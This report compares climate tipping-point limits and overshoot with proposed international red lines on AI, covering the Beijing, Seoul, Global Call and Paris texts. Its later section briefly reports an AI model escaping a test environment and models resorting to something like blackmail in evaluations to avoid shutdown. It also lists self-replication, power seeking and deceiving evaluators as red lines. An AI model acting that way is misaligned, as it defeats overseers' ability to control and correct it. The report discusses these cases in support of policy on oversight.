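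The report also gave a timetable for meeting the limit. To limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions had to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments and companies could write those dates into laws and business plans more easily than a temperature. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, governments resolved to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C, and in practice 1.5°C replaced 2°C as the limit people used to judge climate policy.

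### How the estimated tipping points moved

Two assessments show how much estimates of the danger have changed. In 2008, Timothy Lenton and colleagues published the first widely used list of tipping elements with temperature ranges in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*. In 2022, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, including Lenton, revised the list in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, using newer models, observations and evidence from past climates.

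The published numbers are not directly comparable. As Lenton (2011) notes in *Early warning of climate tipping points*, the 2008 thresholds count warming from the average for 1980–1999. The world had already warmed by about 0.5°C by then, so comparing them with limits that start from pre-industrial times requires adding 0.5°C:

| Tipping element | 2008 range as published | 2008 range above pre-industrial | 2022 range | 2022 best estimate |
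|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1–2°C | 1.5–2.5°C | 0.8–3°C | 1.5°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 3–5°C | 3.5–5.5°C | 1–3°C | 1.5°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 3–5°C | 3.5–5.5°C | 1.4–8°C | 4°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | Not listed | Not listed | 1–2°C | 1.5°C |

After the conversion, the estimated threshold for Greenland falls from 2°C in 2008, the middle of the range, to 1.5°C in 2022, the best estimate. Without the conversion, the threshold seems not to have moved, because the middle of the published 2008 range was also 1.5°C.

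On the 2008 figures, a 2°C limit was 1.5°C below the bottom of the ranges for West Antarctica and the Atlantic circulation, but in the middle of the range for Greenland. A 1.5°C limit would have been 2°C below the first two ranges and at the bottom of Greenland's.

By 2022, the estimates left no safety margin between a 1.5°C limit and the tipping points. The limit lies inside all four ranges and equals the best estimate for the two ice sheets and the corals. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" above the bottom of a range and "likely" above the best estimate. They could not rule out that the 1.1°C of warming at the time had already tipped both ice sheets. The Global Tipping Points assessment of October 2025 lowered the best estimate for corals to 1.2°C, which the world has passed.

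The largest change was in West Antarctica. Much of its ice rests on ground below sea level, and in places that ground slopes downwards inland. If the edge of the ice retreats onto such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster and causes further retreat. In 2022 the edge of the Thwaites glacier was about 30 kilometres from the ridge beyond which this could happen, and was retreating by about a kilometre a year. Evidence also suggests that the ice sheet collapsed during warm periods in the distant past, when temperatures were around 1 to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

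Part of the fall may come from a change in definition. The 2008 list included only systems that would visibly change within about 1,000 years. The 2022 assessment extended this to about 10,000 years, so it counts slow collapses that the earlier one would have left out. An ice sheet just past its threshold shrinks very slowly, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues chose 1.5°C for West Antarctica partly for that reason. The IPCC was more cautious, and in 2021 found only limited evidence that the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet would disappear almost completely at 2 to 3°C. One Greenland model showed no threshold for total collapse, but did show some irreversible loss at roughly 2 to 2.5°C.

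For the Atlantic circulation, the margin disappeared because scientists became less sure where the threshold is. The best estimate is slightly below the middle of the old range, but the range has widened in both directions, from 2°C across to more than 6°C. The low end matches three runs of a single climate model, in which the circulation collapsed at 1.4 to 1.9°C. Most models show it weakening gradually, but the IPCC considers such models generally too stable, and they leave out the fresh water from Greenland's rapid melting.

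The West Antarctic figures are a warning that the ranges themselves may be wrong. The best estimate in 2022 was 2°C below the bottom of the range published in 2008, so a government that had stayed a full degree below that range would still have set its limit too high. *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's announcement of the 2008 paper, described West Antarctica as probably less sensitive than Greenland, but with large uncertainty. The margin looked widest where scientists knew relatively little. A red line for AI could have the same problem if the people setting it measure the margin from the first estimates and have no way to move the line later.

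### Whether Paris chose the right range

In 2016, Schellnhuber and colleagues defended the Paris range on grounds of systemic risk and thought the world could still achieve it through sweeping economic change. Under the thresholds they used, which Armstrong McKay and colleagues reproduce, coral reefs, mountain glaciers, Arctic summer sea ice and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica could begin to tip at 1 to 1.3°C. The Atlantic circulation, the Amazon, the northern forests and the other systems would not begin to tip below 3.5°C.

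Given those numbers, the Paris range was a sensible place for a limit. Protecting the first group completely would have required a limit of about 1°C, which the world had almost reached. A limit of 2°C would still have left a margin of 1.5°C before the second group. Schellnhuber and colleagues did not claim that staying within the range would avoid every tipping point. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* cites their warning that the Greenland ice sheet and the Arctic summer sea ice could pass their thresholds even if governments meet the Paris goal.

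The 2022 ranges remove much of the gap between the two groups. The Atlantic circulation and the southern edge of the northern forests could now tip at as little as 1.4°C of warming, and the Amazon and parts of East Antarctica at 2°C, although the best estimates for all four are still between 3 and 4°C. The 2016 argument therefore still holds if governments are content to stay below the best estimates, but not if they want to stay below the whole range, as the idea of a safety margin suggests they should.

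Later estimates also show that the lower end of the Paris range is safer than the upper end. Warming from 1.5 to 2°C would cross the best-estimate thresholds for an abrupt loss of winter ice in the Barents Sea (1.6°C), a collapse of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea (1.8°C) and the loss of most mountain glaciers (2°C). Armstrong McKay and colleagues consider their results strong support for trying to stay at 1.5°C. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) goes further and calls 1.5°C "a limit, not an aspirational goal". This is stricter than the treaty's wording, "pursuing efforts", and rests largely on evidence that appeared after the treaty.

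### What tipping risk contributed

The 1.5°C figure and much of the political pressure for it came from countries worried about their survival. The islands demanded it in 2009, when published ranges put the tipping points for West Antarctica and the Atlantic circulation well above 2°C. Of the systems compared here, only Greenland then gave a tipping-point reason to prefer 1.5°C to 2°C, and its melting threatens islands through the sea-level rise they already feared.

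Most of the evidence in the expert dialogue concerned ordinary damage that grows as the world warms, such as heat, poor harvests, water shortages, coastal flooding and the loss of species. Experts also told delegates that the risk of tipping probably differed meaningfully between 1.5 and 2°C, and *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* lists the wish to avoid tipping as one influence on the Paris goal. But 1.5°C was not derived from any tipping threshold in the dialogue, where the danger to the ice sheets was rated as moderate even at 2°C. Tipping risk gave governments another reason for caution in 2015, but it became a reason for 1.5°C in particular only later, when several best estimates of tipping thresholds turned out to be close to that figure.

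Coral reefs are part of all these arguments. The dialogue treated them as a threatened ecosystem, the 2022 assessment lists them as a tipping element, and many island communities depend on them for their livelihoods.

The reasons lead to different advice once the world misses the limit. If the reason for 1.5°C is ordinary damage, then 1.6°C is somewhat worse, and stopping there is still well worth the effort. If an ice sheet tips at 1.5°C, the extra tenth of a degree could eventually raise sea levels by metres unless temperatures come back down. Most proposed AI red lines rely on the second kind of reason, so exactly where the danger begins matters more for them than it did for the negotiators in Paris.

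### Whether 1.5°C is too high for the ice sheets

Armstrong McKay and colleagues noted in 2022 that, feasibility aside, limiting warming to about 1°C would minimise the chance of crossing tipping points. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023) also put the safe limit at 1°C, based partly on tipping thresholds and partly on the range of temperatures over roughly the past 10,000 years. It noted that scientists had proposed the same limit in 1990.

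In 2025 the glaciologist Chris Stokes and three colleagues published a review, *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, that combined satellite records, models and evidence of past sea levels. It reported that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets were losing ice about four times as fast as in the 1990s. It concluded that even if warming stayed at its present level of about 1.2°C, the sea would probably rise by several metres over the coming centuries. Stokes and his colleagues suggested that a safe level might be around 1°C or lower, but offered this as a hypothesis that needs more work.

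Other recent results for Greenland are less clear-cut. Abrams and colleagues give a range that starts at the same temperature as the 2022 range and ends slightly higher. Willeit and colleagues found a link between peak warming and eventual ice loss, which supports keeping the peak low but does not show that the danger starts at 1.5°C.

The case that 1.5°C is too high is strongest if the world stays at that temperature. Stokes and colleagues assumed sustained warmth when they estimated several metres of sea-level rise, which would take centuries. A short peak at 1.5°C followed by cooling could do much less harm. The Paris Agreement does not specify how long the world may stay at 1.5°C, so it is unclear which of these governments intend.

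### 1.5°C in court

Courts at first left the choice of temperature limit largely to governments. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, but it described this as a minimum and left any further cuts to politicians. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court acknowledged the danger of tipping points and the IPCC's finding that a limit of 1.5°C clearly reduces it. Because the IPCC had also documented considerable uncertainty, the court decided that the legislature still had significant freedom to choose its temperature target. The Structured Expert Dialogue had instead treated uncertainty as a reason for a stricter limit.

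In July 2025, the International Court of Justice took a firmer position, finding that 1.5°C had become the primary temperature goal that the parties to the Paris Agreement had agreed on. The Agreement itself had committed governments only to try for 1.5°C, but the court relied on decisions they had taken since 2015, including the one in Glasgow. The UN General Assembly had asked the court for an advisory opinion on countries' climate obligations after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu.

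The court held that countries must prepare their national climate plans with stringent care, and that the plans together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. A country that breaches its obligations may have to pay compensation if the injured country can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the harm. The islands had failed to get a basis for such claims into the Paris text, but the court found one in general international law. Its opinion is not binding, but national courts can draw on it.

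The judges took the 1.5°C figure from what governments had agreed and did not establish that it is safe. New evidence about the ice sheets would therefore not lower this legal standard unless governments first agreed on a stricter temperature goal. They took six years to move from including 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement to making a firmer commitment to it in Glasgow.

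## How long a warming limit can be exceeded before a change is committed

November 2026 was the first month on record in which the world was more than 2°C warmer than in 1850–1900. The news agency AFP calculated a figure of 2.05°C using data from Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring programme (*World crosses 2C warming threshold in November*, The Korea Herald, 2026). A very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, added to the heat. The Paris limits refer to warming over decades, so one hot month does not breach them, but long-term warming will soon pass 1.5°C. The changes this commits the world to depend on how far the temperature rises above each tipping point, how long it stays there and how fast the system responds.

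### Where warming stands

Copernicus considers it virtually certain that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5°C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Only 2024 has done so before. Copernicus also expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed 1.5°C.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) combines nine datasets and gets slightly lower figures. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the first nine months of 2026 at about 1.47°C, but most of El Niño's effect was still to come. Jeong (2026), in the Korean news outlet iNews24, lists the WMO's figures for earlier years, each ±0.13°C. The figures for 2023 to 2025 average 1.48°C, so whether the last few years have exceeded 1.5°C depends on whose data one uses.

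| Period | Warming above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| November 2026 (Copernicus) | 2.05°C |
| January–September 2026 (WMO) | 1.47°C |
| 2025 (WMO) | 1.43°C |
| 2024 (WMO) | 1.55°C |
| 2023 (WMO) | 1.46°C |
| Human-induced warming in 2025 | 1.37°C |
| Average for 2016–2025 | 1.26°C |

The last two figures come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), which separates human-induced warming from natural swings such as El Niño. Human-induced warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade and at that rate will pass 1.5°C around 2030. The ten-year average is lower because it reflects conditions around the middle of the decade. A government that waited for such an average to reach 1.5°C would learn of the crossing about five years late.

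The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) no longer expects the world to stay below the 1.5°C limit. Its annual emissions report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), calls the crossing "imminent and unavoidable". Even in the lowest scenario UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8°C in the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, after roughly 70 years above the limit.

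Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues concluded in *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that warm-water coral reefs are passing their tipping point, which they put at 1.2°C of warming, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Corals live with algae that supply most of their food. In water that is too warm, they expel the algae and turn white, and if the heat lasts, they starve. Reefs can recover from one bleaching, but hot spells now come too close together for many of them to do so.

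Because 1.5°C is the top of their estimated range for the reefs' tipping point, Lenton and colleagues consider it virtually certain that reefs would tip even if warming stopped at 1.5°C without overshoot. They expect reefs to survive on a meaningful scale only if warming falls back to about 1.2°C, and eventually to 1°C or less. UNEP's best scenario does not bring warming down that far this century.

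### Why a short overshoot can be safe

Ice sheets may allow more time. When warming passes a tipping point, an ice sheet's original state is no longer stable, but the ice takes time to respond. If the temperature falls soon enough, that state becomes stable again before the ice sheet has changed too much to return to it, and the ice sheet recovers.

The simplest equation for a fold, the kind of tipping point at which the stable state disappears, shows how much time there is:

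dx/dt = kx² + r

Here x is the state of the system, for example the amount of ice lost, measured from its value at the tipping point. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. The variable r is the amount by which the temperature exceeds the threshold, and it is negative when the temperature is below the threshold. The constant k is larger for systems that respond faster.

Below the threshold, the speed is zero at the floor of the valley, where x = −√(−r/k), and at the top of the ridge, where x = +√(−r/k). As the temperature rises towards the threshold, r approaches zero and the two points move closer until they meet at x = 0. Above the threshold, kx² + r is always positive, so the system has no equilibrium and x keeps growing.

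Suppose that the temperature jumps to an amount R above the threshold, stays there for a time t, and then drops back. The system moves slowest around x = 0, where its speed is only R. This slow stretch reaches about √(R/k) to either side, because beyond that distance kx² is larger than R and the system accelerates. Dividing the distance by the speed gives a crossing time of roughly 1/√(kR). Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, solved the equation exactly and found that for small overshoots the time is π/√(kR). The system therefore recovers if t is shorter than that. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives:

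R × t² < π²/k

Under the inverse-square law for safe overshoot, the size of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration must stay below a constant that depends on how fast the system responds.

Real temperatures change gradually, and *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) had already derived the law for a driver that rises smoothly to a peak and falls again. The form is the same, but the constant is 4/k instead of π²/k (written in the paper as 16/d, where d = 4k). The smooth path allows less overshoot because the temperature stays close to the threshold for a while before and after exceeding it, when the valley is shallow and the ridge is near.

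The law was tested on a simplified model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the tipping point depends on how much sunlight the planet reflects. Close to the threshold, the model's boundary between tipping and recovery matched the law's prediction.

For example, if a system can just survive 0.1°C above its threshold for 100 years, the constant is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. If the overshoot lasts 50 years, the permitted exceedance is 1,000 ÷ 50² = 0.4°C, so halving the time allows four times the exceedance. If it lasts 200 years, the permitted exceedance is 0.025°C, which is too small to measure reliably in the global average temperature.

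In Fortune's (2026) report on an earlier UNEP study of overshoot, Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, advised limiting the peak first and then shortening the time above 1.5°C. This advice is compatible with the law, even though the law squares only the duration, because a lower peak also shortens the overshoot. If the temperature rises and falls at fixed rates, halving the peak exceedance also halves the duration, so R × t² falls to an eighth. A lower peak also reduces the ordinary damage from heat and drought.

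### Where the law is too generous

The inverse-square law holds only for small overshoots. Enache and colleagues found that the limit becomes stricter once the exceedance is about as large as the amount by which the temperature falls back below the threshold. When the two are equal, the sudden jump in their equation can last only half as long as the inverse-square law would allow. For much larger overshoots, the limit applies to R × t instead of R × t², so halving the time permits only twice the exceedance.

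The temperature to which the world returns is therefore important. UNEP's best scenario brings warming back down only to 1.5°C by 2100, which is the 2022 best estimate for the tipping points of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. If that estimate is right, warming would return to the threshold without going below it, and the ice sheets would have little tendency to recover. If Greenland's threshold is at 1.7°C or higher, as Bochow and colleagues estimate, the same scenario would leave its ice sheet in a much better position.

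A few unusually hot years can also tip a system during an overshoot that would otherwise be safe. When Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber added such random disturbances to their equations, they could calculate only the probability of tipping for each combination of size and duration. Combinations with the same probability still followed the inverse-square law over part of the range, but departed from it when the disturbances were large or the driver changed slowly. A government could use the law to compare overshoots, but not to find a safe number of years, because nobody knows k or the exact threshold for any large part of the climate.

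### Which systems could survive a century

In their 2022 assessment, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated how long each change would take. These times are a rough guide to how long a system can stay above its threshold before the change is committed. In the equation above, the change is committed once the system has crossed the slow stretch around x = 0, which takes up most of the time. At a given exceedance, a system that responds ten times more slowly can therefore stay above its threshold ten times as long.

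| Tipping element | Time for the change to unfold | Could it survive a century above its threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | About 10 years | No |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | About 50 years (15–300) | Doubtful, unless the exceedance is very small |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | About 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Possibly, but some glaciers may not |
| Greenland ice sheet | About 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Probably, if the temperature then falls far enough |

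The answers in the last column come from comparing a century with the response times. Only the answer for Greenland is also supported by detailed simulations of overshoot, which Bochow and colleagues ran.

The Atlantic circulation is the hardest to classify. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) applied the inverse-square law to global warming and counted the circulation among the slow systems, for which a temporary exceedance need not cause a collapse. That is reasonable if a collapse takes 300 years, but not if it takes 15. A mild overshoot might never reach the circulation's threshold, since the best estimate is about 4°C. But if the threshold is 1.4°C, the bottom of its range, warming may already have passed it.

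The response time of a whole system can be a misleading guide to how long a limit can be exceeded, because one part of a slow system can soon commit the rest to collapse. In West Antarctica, if the edge of the Thwaites glacier keeps retreating at its 2022 pace, it will reach its critical ridge in the early 2050s, around when temperatures peak in UNEP's best scenario. The retreat beyond the ridge could then sustain itself for many centuries, even though most of the ice sheet would still be in place when the temperature began to fall.

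### When one system pushes another

The inverse-square law describes each system in isolation, but tipping elements affect one another. Fresh water from Greenland's melting ice weakens the Atlantic circulation. If the circulation collapsed, less heat would reach the north, which would help preserve Greenland's ice, but the seas around Antarctica would warm. Some of these links raise the chance of a cascade and others lower it.

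Wunderling and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades in a network model*, modelled how the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest respond together to a temperature overshoot. In the model, each has a threshold and a response time, and each can push the others towards or away from tipping. They ran the model many times with different thresholds and link strengths, because neither is known precisely. They also varied the peak temperature, the time taken to come down from it and the final stable temperature.

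Overshoots increased the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent compared with scenarios that reached the same final temperature without overshooting, even when that temperature was within the Paris range. Wunderling and colleagues concluded that the world could avoid high risks only if the overshoot was small and the temperature eventually settled at or below about 1.2°C, its level at the time, so returning to 1.5°C would not be enough.

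In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, Möller and colleagues modelled the same four elements but used scenarios based on actual climate policies. If governments followed the policies of the time until 2100, the chance that at least one element would tip by 2300 was 45 per cent (range 23 to 71 per cent), even when temperatures later returned below 1.5°C. The risk rose with every tenth of a degree of overshoot, and much faster once peak warming exceeded 2°C.

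Both models are highly simplified, representing an entire ice sheet or ocean current with a single equation much like the one above. Their thresholds are assumptions taken from other studies, and if those are too low, the models exaggerate the risk. The precise percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the comparison between scenarios is more reliable because the same assumptions apply to paths with and without an overshoot.

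In February 2026, Sinet and colleagues worked out mathematically when a fast system can avoid tipping while a slow system that influences it tips. In their basic example, the slow system changes twenty times more slowly than the fast one and is not influenced by it. If the link between the two is weak, the fast system never crosses its threshold. If the link is stronger, the fast system crosses its threshold and returns, and if the link is stronger still, the fast system tips.

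Their criterion, like the inverse-square law, compares how far the push exceeds the threshold with how long it stays near its peak. The effect of the slow system's speed depends on how it exerts the push:

- If the push depends on the state of the slow system, a slower change holds the fast system beyond its threshold for longer. The permitted exceedance shrinks in proportion to the speed, so a change half as fast allows half the exceedance.
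- If the push depends on how fast the slow system is changing, a slower change also pushes less hard. It may never take the fast system past its threshold.

Greenland affects the Atlantic circulation largely through how fast its ice melts, because the circulation weakens when more fresh water arrives each year. Slowing the loss of ice could therefore protect the circulation even if it did not save the ice sheet. This result is more hopeful than those of the two network models, but the criterion covers only small overshoots and one-way influences, while Greenland's ice and the Atlantic circulation influence each other.

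Cascades also make an overshoot harder to undo. If a collapsing ice sheet is pushing an ocean current past its threshold, lowering the temperature helps only if it slows the collapse in time. Imperial College London's *Dangerous overshoot of 1.5°C warming threshold must be limited* reports a warning in UNEP's overshoot study that staying above 1.5°C for longer makes major ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation more likely to tip.

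### Bringing the temperature back down

A safe overshoot requires the temperature to fall, but stopping emissions would do little more than stop it from rising. According to Eos, the world would have to reach net-negative emissions, which means removing more greenhouse gas from the air each year than it emits.

Lowering warming from 1.7 or 1.8°C to 1.5°C would mean removing about 440 to 670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, if removal cools the world by as much as emission warms it. This follows from the IPCC's estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C. Forster and colleagues put carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 at about 43 billion tonnes, so the removal would equal ten to fifteen years of emissions at that rate. Cuts in methane, which stays in the air for only about a decade, could supply some of the cooling.

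Temperatures would fall slowly even if everything went to plan. In UNEP's best scenario, the world cools by 0.2 or 0.3°C in about 50 years, or roughly 0.05°C per decade. It is now warming about five times as fast. Most of the time above 1.5°C would therefore come after the peak, and since the duration is squared in the law, a delay in carbon removal could do as much harm as a higher peak.

According to Carbon Brief, UNEP's scenario requires emissions to fall from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Even if countries keep their existing pledges in full, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Richard Betts, a climate scientist, told Fortune that the overshoot would probably last "many, many decades".

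It may also be hard to tell whether a return to the limit has worked. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* compared a world that overshoots 1.5°C and comes back to it by 2100 with one that does not overshoot. Some differences remained in 2100. Showing whether they later disappeared would have required much longer simulations, which the researchers lacked the time and computing power to run. People living in 2100 could likewise measure warming of 1.5°C and still not know whether an ice sheet was recovering or already committed to shrinking.

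Crossing 1.5°C does not immediately commit the world to losing an ice sheet, because ice sheets respond slowly and people may still be able to lower the temperature in time. Coral reefs respond so quickly that lowering the temperature later would not save most of them. Saving the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets after an overshoot depends on removing carbon on a scale that nobody has yet attempted, before the slowest part of the collapse is over. Any other limit, including a red line for AI, can be safely exceeded for a time only if the harm develops similarly slowly and someone can bring its cause back below the limit.

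## Proposals for international red lines on AI

Since 2024, scientists, companies and heads of government have all proposed limits that AI systems should not cross. None of these limits yet has an agreed, measurable level. The United States and China are home to the leading developers, but neither signed the two declarations that other governments issued in autumn 2026. The case for red lines also depends on the claim that a clear line helps rivals to hold back together, which economists have come close to testing in the laboratory.

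### Five lines from Beijing

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and lists five:

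- **Replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
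- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception ban capabilities, which tests could in principle reveal before any harm occurs, while the line on power seeking bans only the act. The line on deception supports the other four, because tests are unreliable if a system can hide its abilities from its testers.

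None of the five red lines has a numerical threshold, so where each one falls depends on how people interpret words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The scientists recognised this and asked for methods of measuring each line to be developed before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross it. Their statement is not binding, but they wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and governments to register large training runs. They also proposed that a country should have access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules good enough, which would give governments a reason to comply even if they doubted the danger.

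### Company thresholds from Seoul

Two months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below its thresholds.

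This last promise comes close to a red line. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore keep the promise while building a system that another company would consider intolerable.

Ministers from the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States, agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The summit in Paris produced no shared thresholds. China signed the summit's general declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to.

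### The Global Call's examples and deadline

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They include leading researchers from the United States and China, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). No government has signed, because the organisers addressed the call to governments rather than asking them to sign it.

The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, give ten examples of possible red lines. Six restrict how people use AI:

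- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- passing off an AI system as a human
- producing sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- using superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations

The other four concern the systems themselves. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

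The organisers do not endorse any of the ten examples, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The examples vary widely in precision. A line against AI systems deciding on a nuclear launch needs no scale, because either a human makes the decision or an AI system does. A line at persuasion beyond "human expert levels" requires somebody to choose the experts, the audience and the test.

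The organisers cite earlier treaties as evidence that agreement is possible. One is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which middle-sized countries and campaigners achieved even though the largest military powers refused to join. This precedent applies poorly to AI. Each country that gives up mines reduces casualties, whatever other countries do. But if 100 countries banned self-improving AI and the United States and China did not, the companies most likely to build it could continue. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are better precedents because the major powers joined them, although only the chemical weapons treaty has a body to verify compliance.

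The text asks for an agreement to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. But the next steps the organisers suggest include only starting negotiations by then, which the UN General Assembly could invite or a group of willing states could launch. The organisers also hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. Their account of progress lists six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no red lines that governments have adopted.

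By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general urged countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That period would end almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

### The appeals of September 2026

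On 7 September 2026, in one of two appeals he made that month, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that the countries that host or supply AI development should agree on international red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his most concrete suggestion, which is that an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to stop them from turning it off.

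Both behaviours Türk described had already occurred in some form, so if governments adopted the description as a red line, they would be prohibiting something AI models had already done. OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than one laboratory had also published evaluations in which models resorted to something like blackmail.

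A week later Türk warned governments and AI developers in an open letter that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) reports that he asked countries with frontier AI companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the systems can do and make companies examine their effects on human rights. He also asked the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition between them would not weaken the rules of both, though none of his requests is binding.

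On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. Norway, Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign. *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reports that about 30 countries had signed by early November.

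The leaders affirm that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with testing before release and access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

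This is the only passage about thresholds. The leaders do not say what the thresholds are or who would set them, and they do not promise to stop anything once a system crosses one. Governments would begin to confer only after that happened. This can work if the thresholds are far enough from the danger to leave governments time to meet, decide and enforce their decision.

Three days later, a group of civil society organisations called for a specific limit in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, until developers can do it safely. They argue that dealing with every other risk takes time, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the technology and the institutions that oversee it. A limit on self-improvement would therefore slow the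 approach to the other red lines, much as the WBGU's limit on the rate of warming would have slowed the approach to 2°C.

AI companies already have thresholds for this kind of research, which they set, measure and judge themselves. AI Safety Connect wants governments to turn these into one common threshold that independent experts verify, but the signatories do not propose a level for it. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

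### The Paris Call

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting of about 50 people. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

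The verbs in the declaration show how much each party promised. The signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings. They also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a company's duties depend on the country. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. All the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help as ways to do this.

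The shutdown promise is the closest thing to a red line in the text, but it covers only operations within the developers' control. It would therefore not cover a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers.

The declaration contains no threshold and no shared limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, thinks the declaration is too weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

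| Text | Who signed | Does it set a threshold? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Individual scientists | Five lines without measurable levels | Scientists, no governments |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Each company sets its own | Companies from both |
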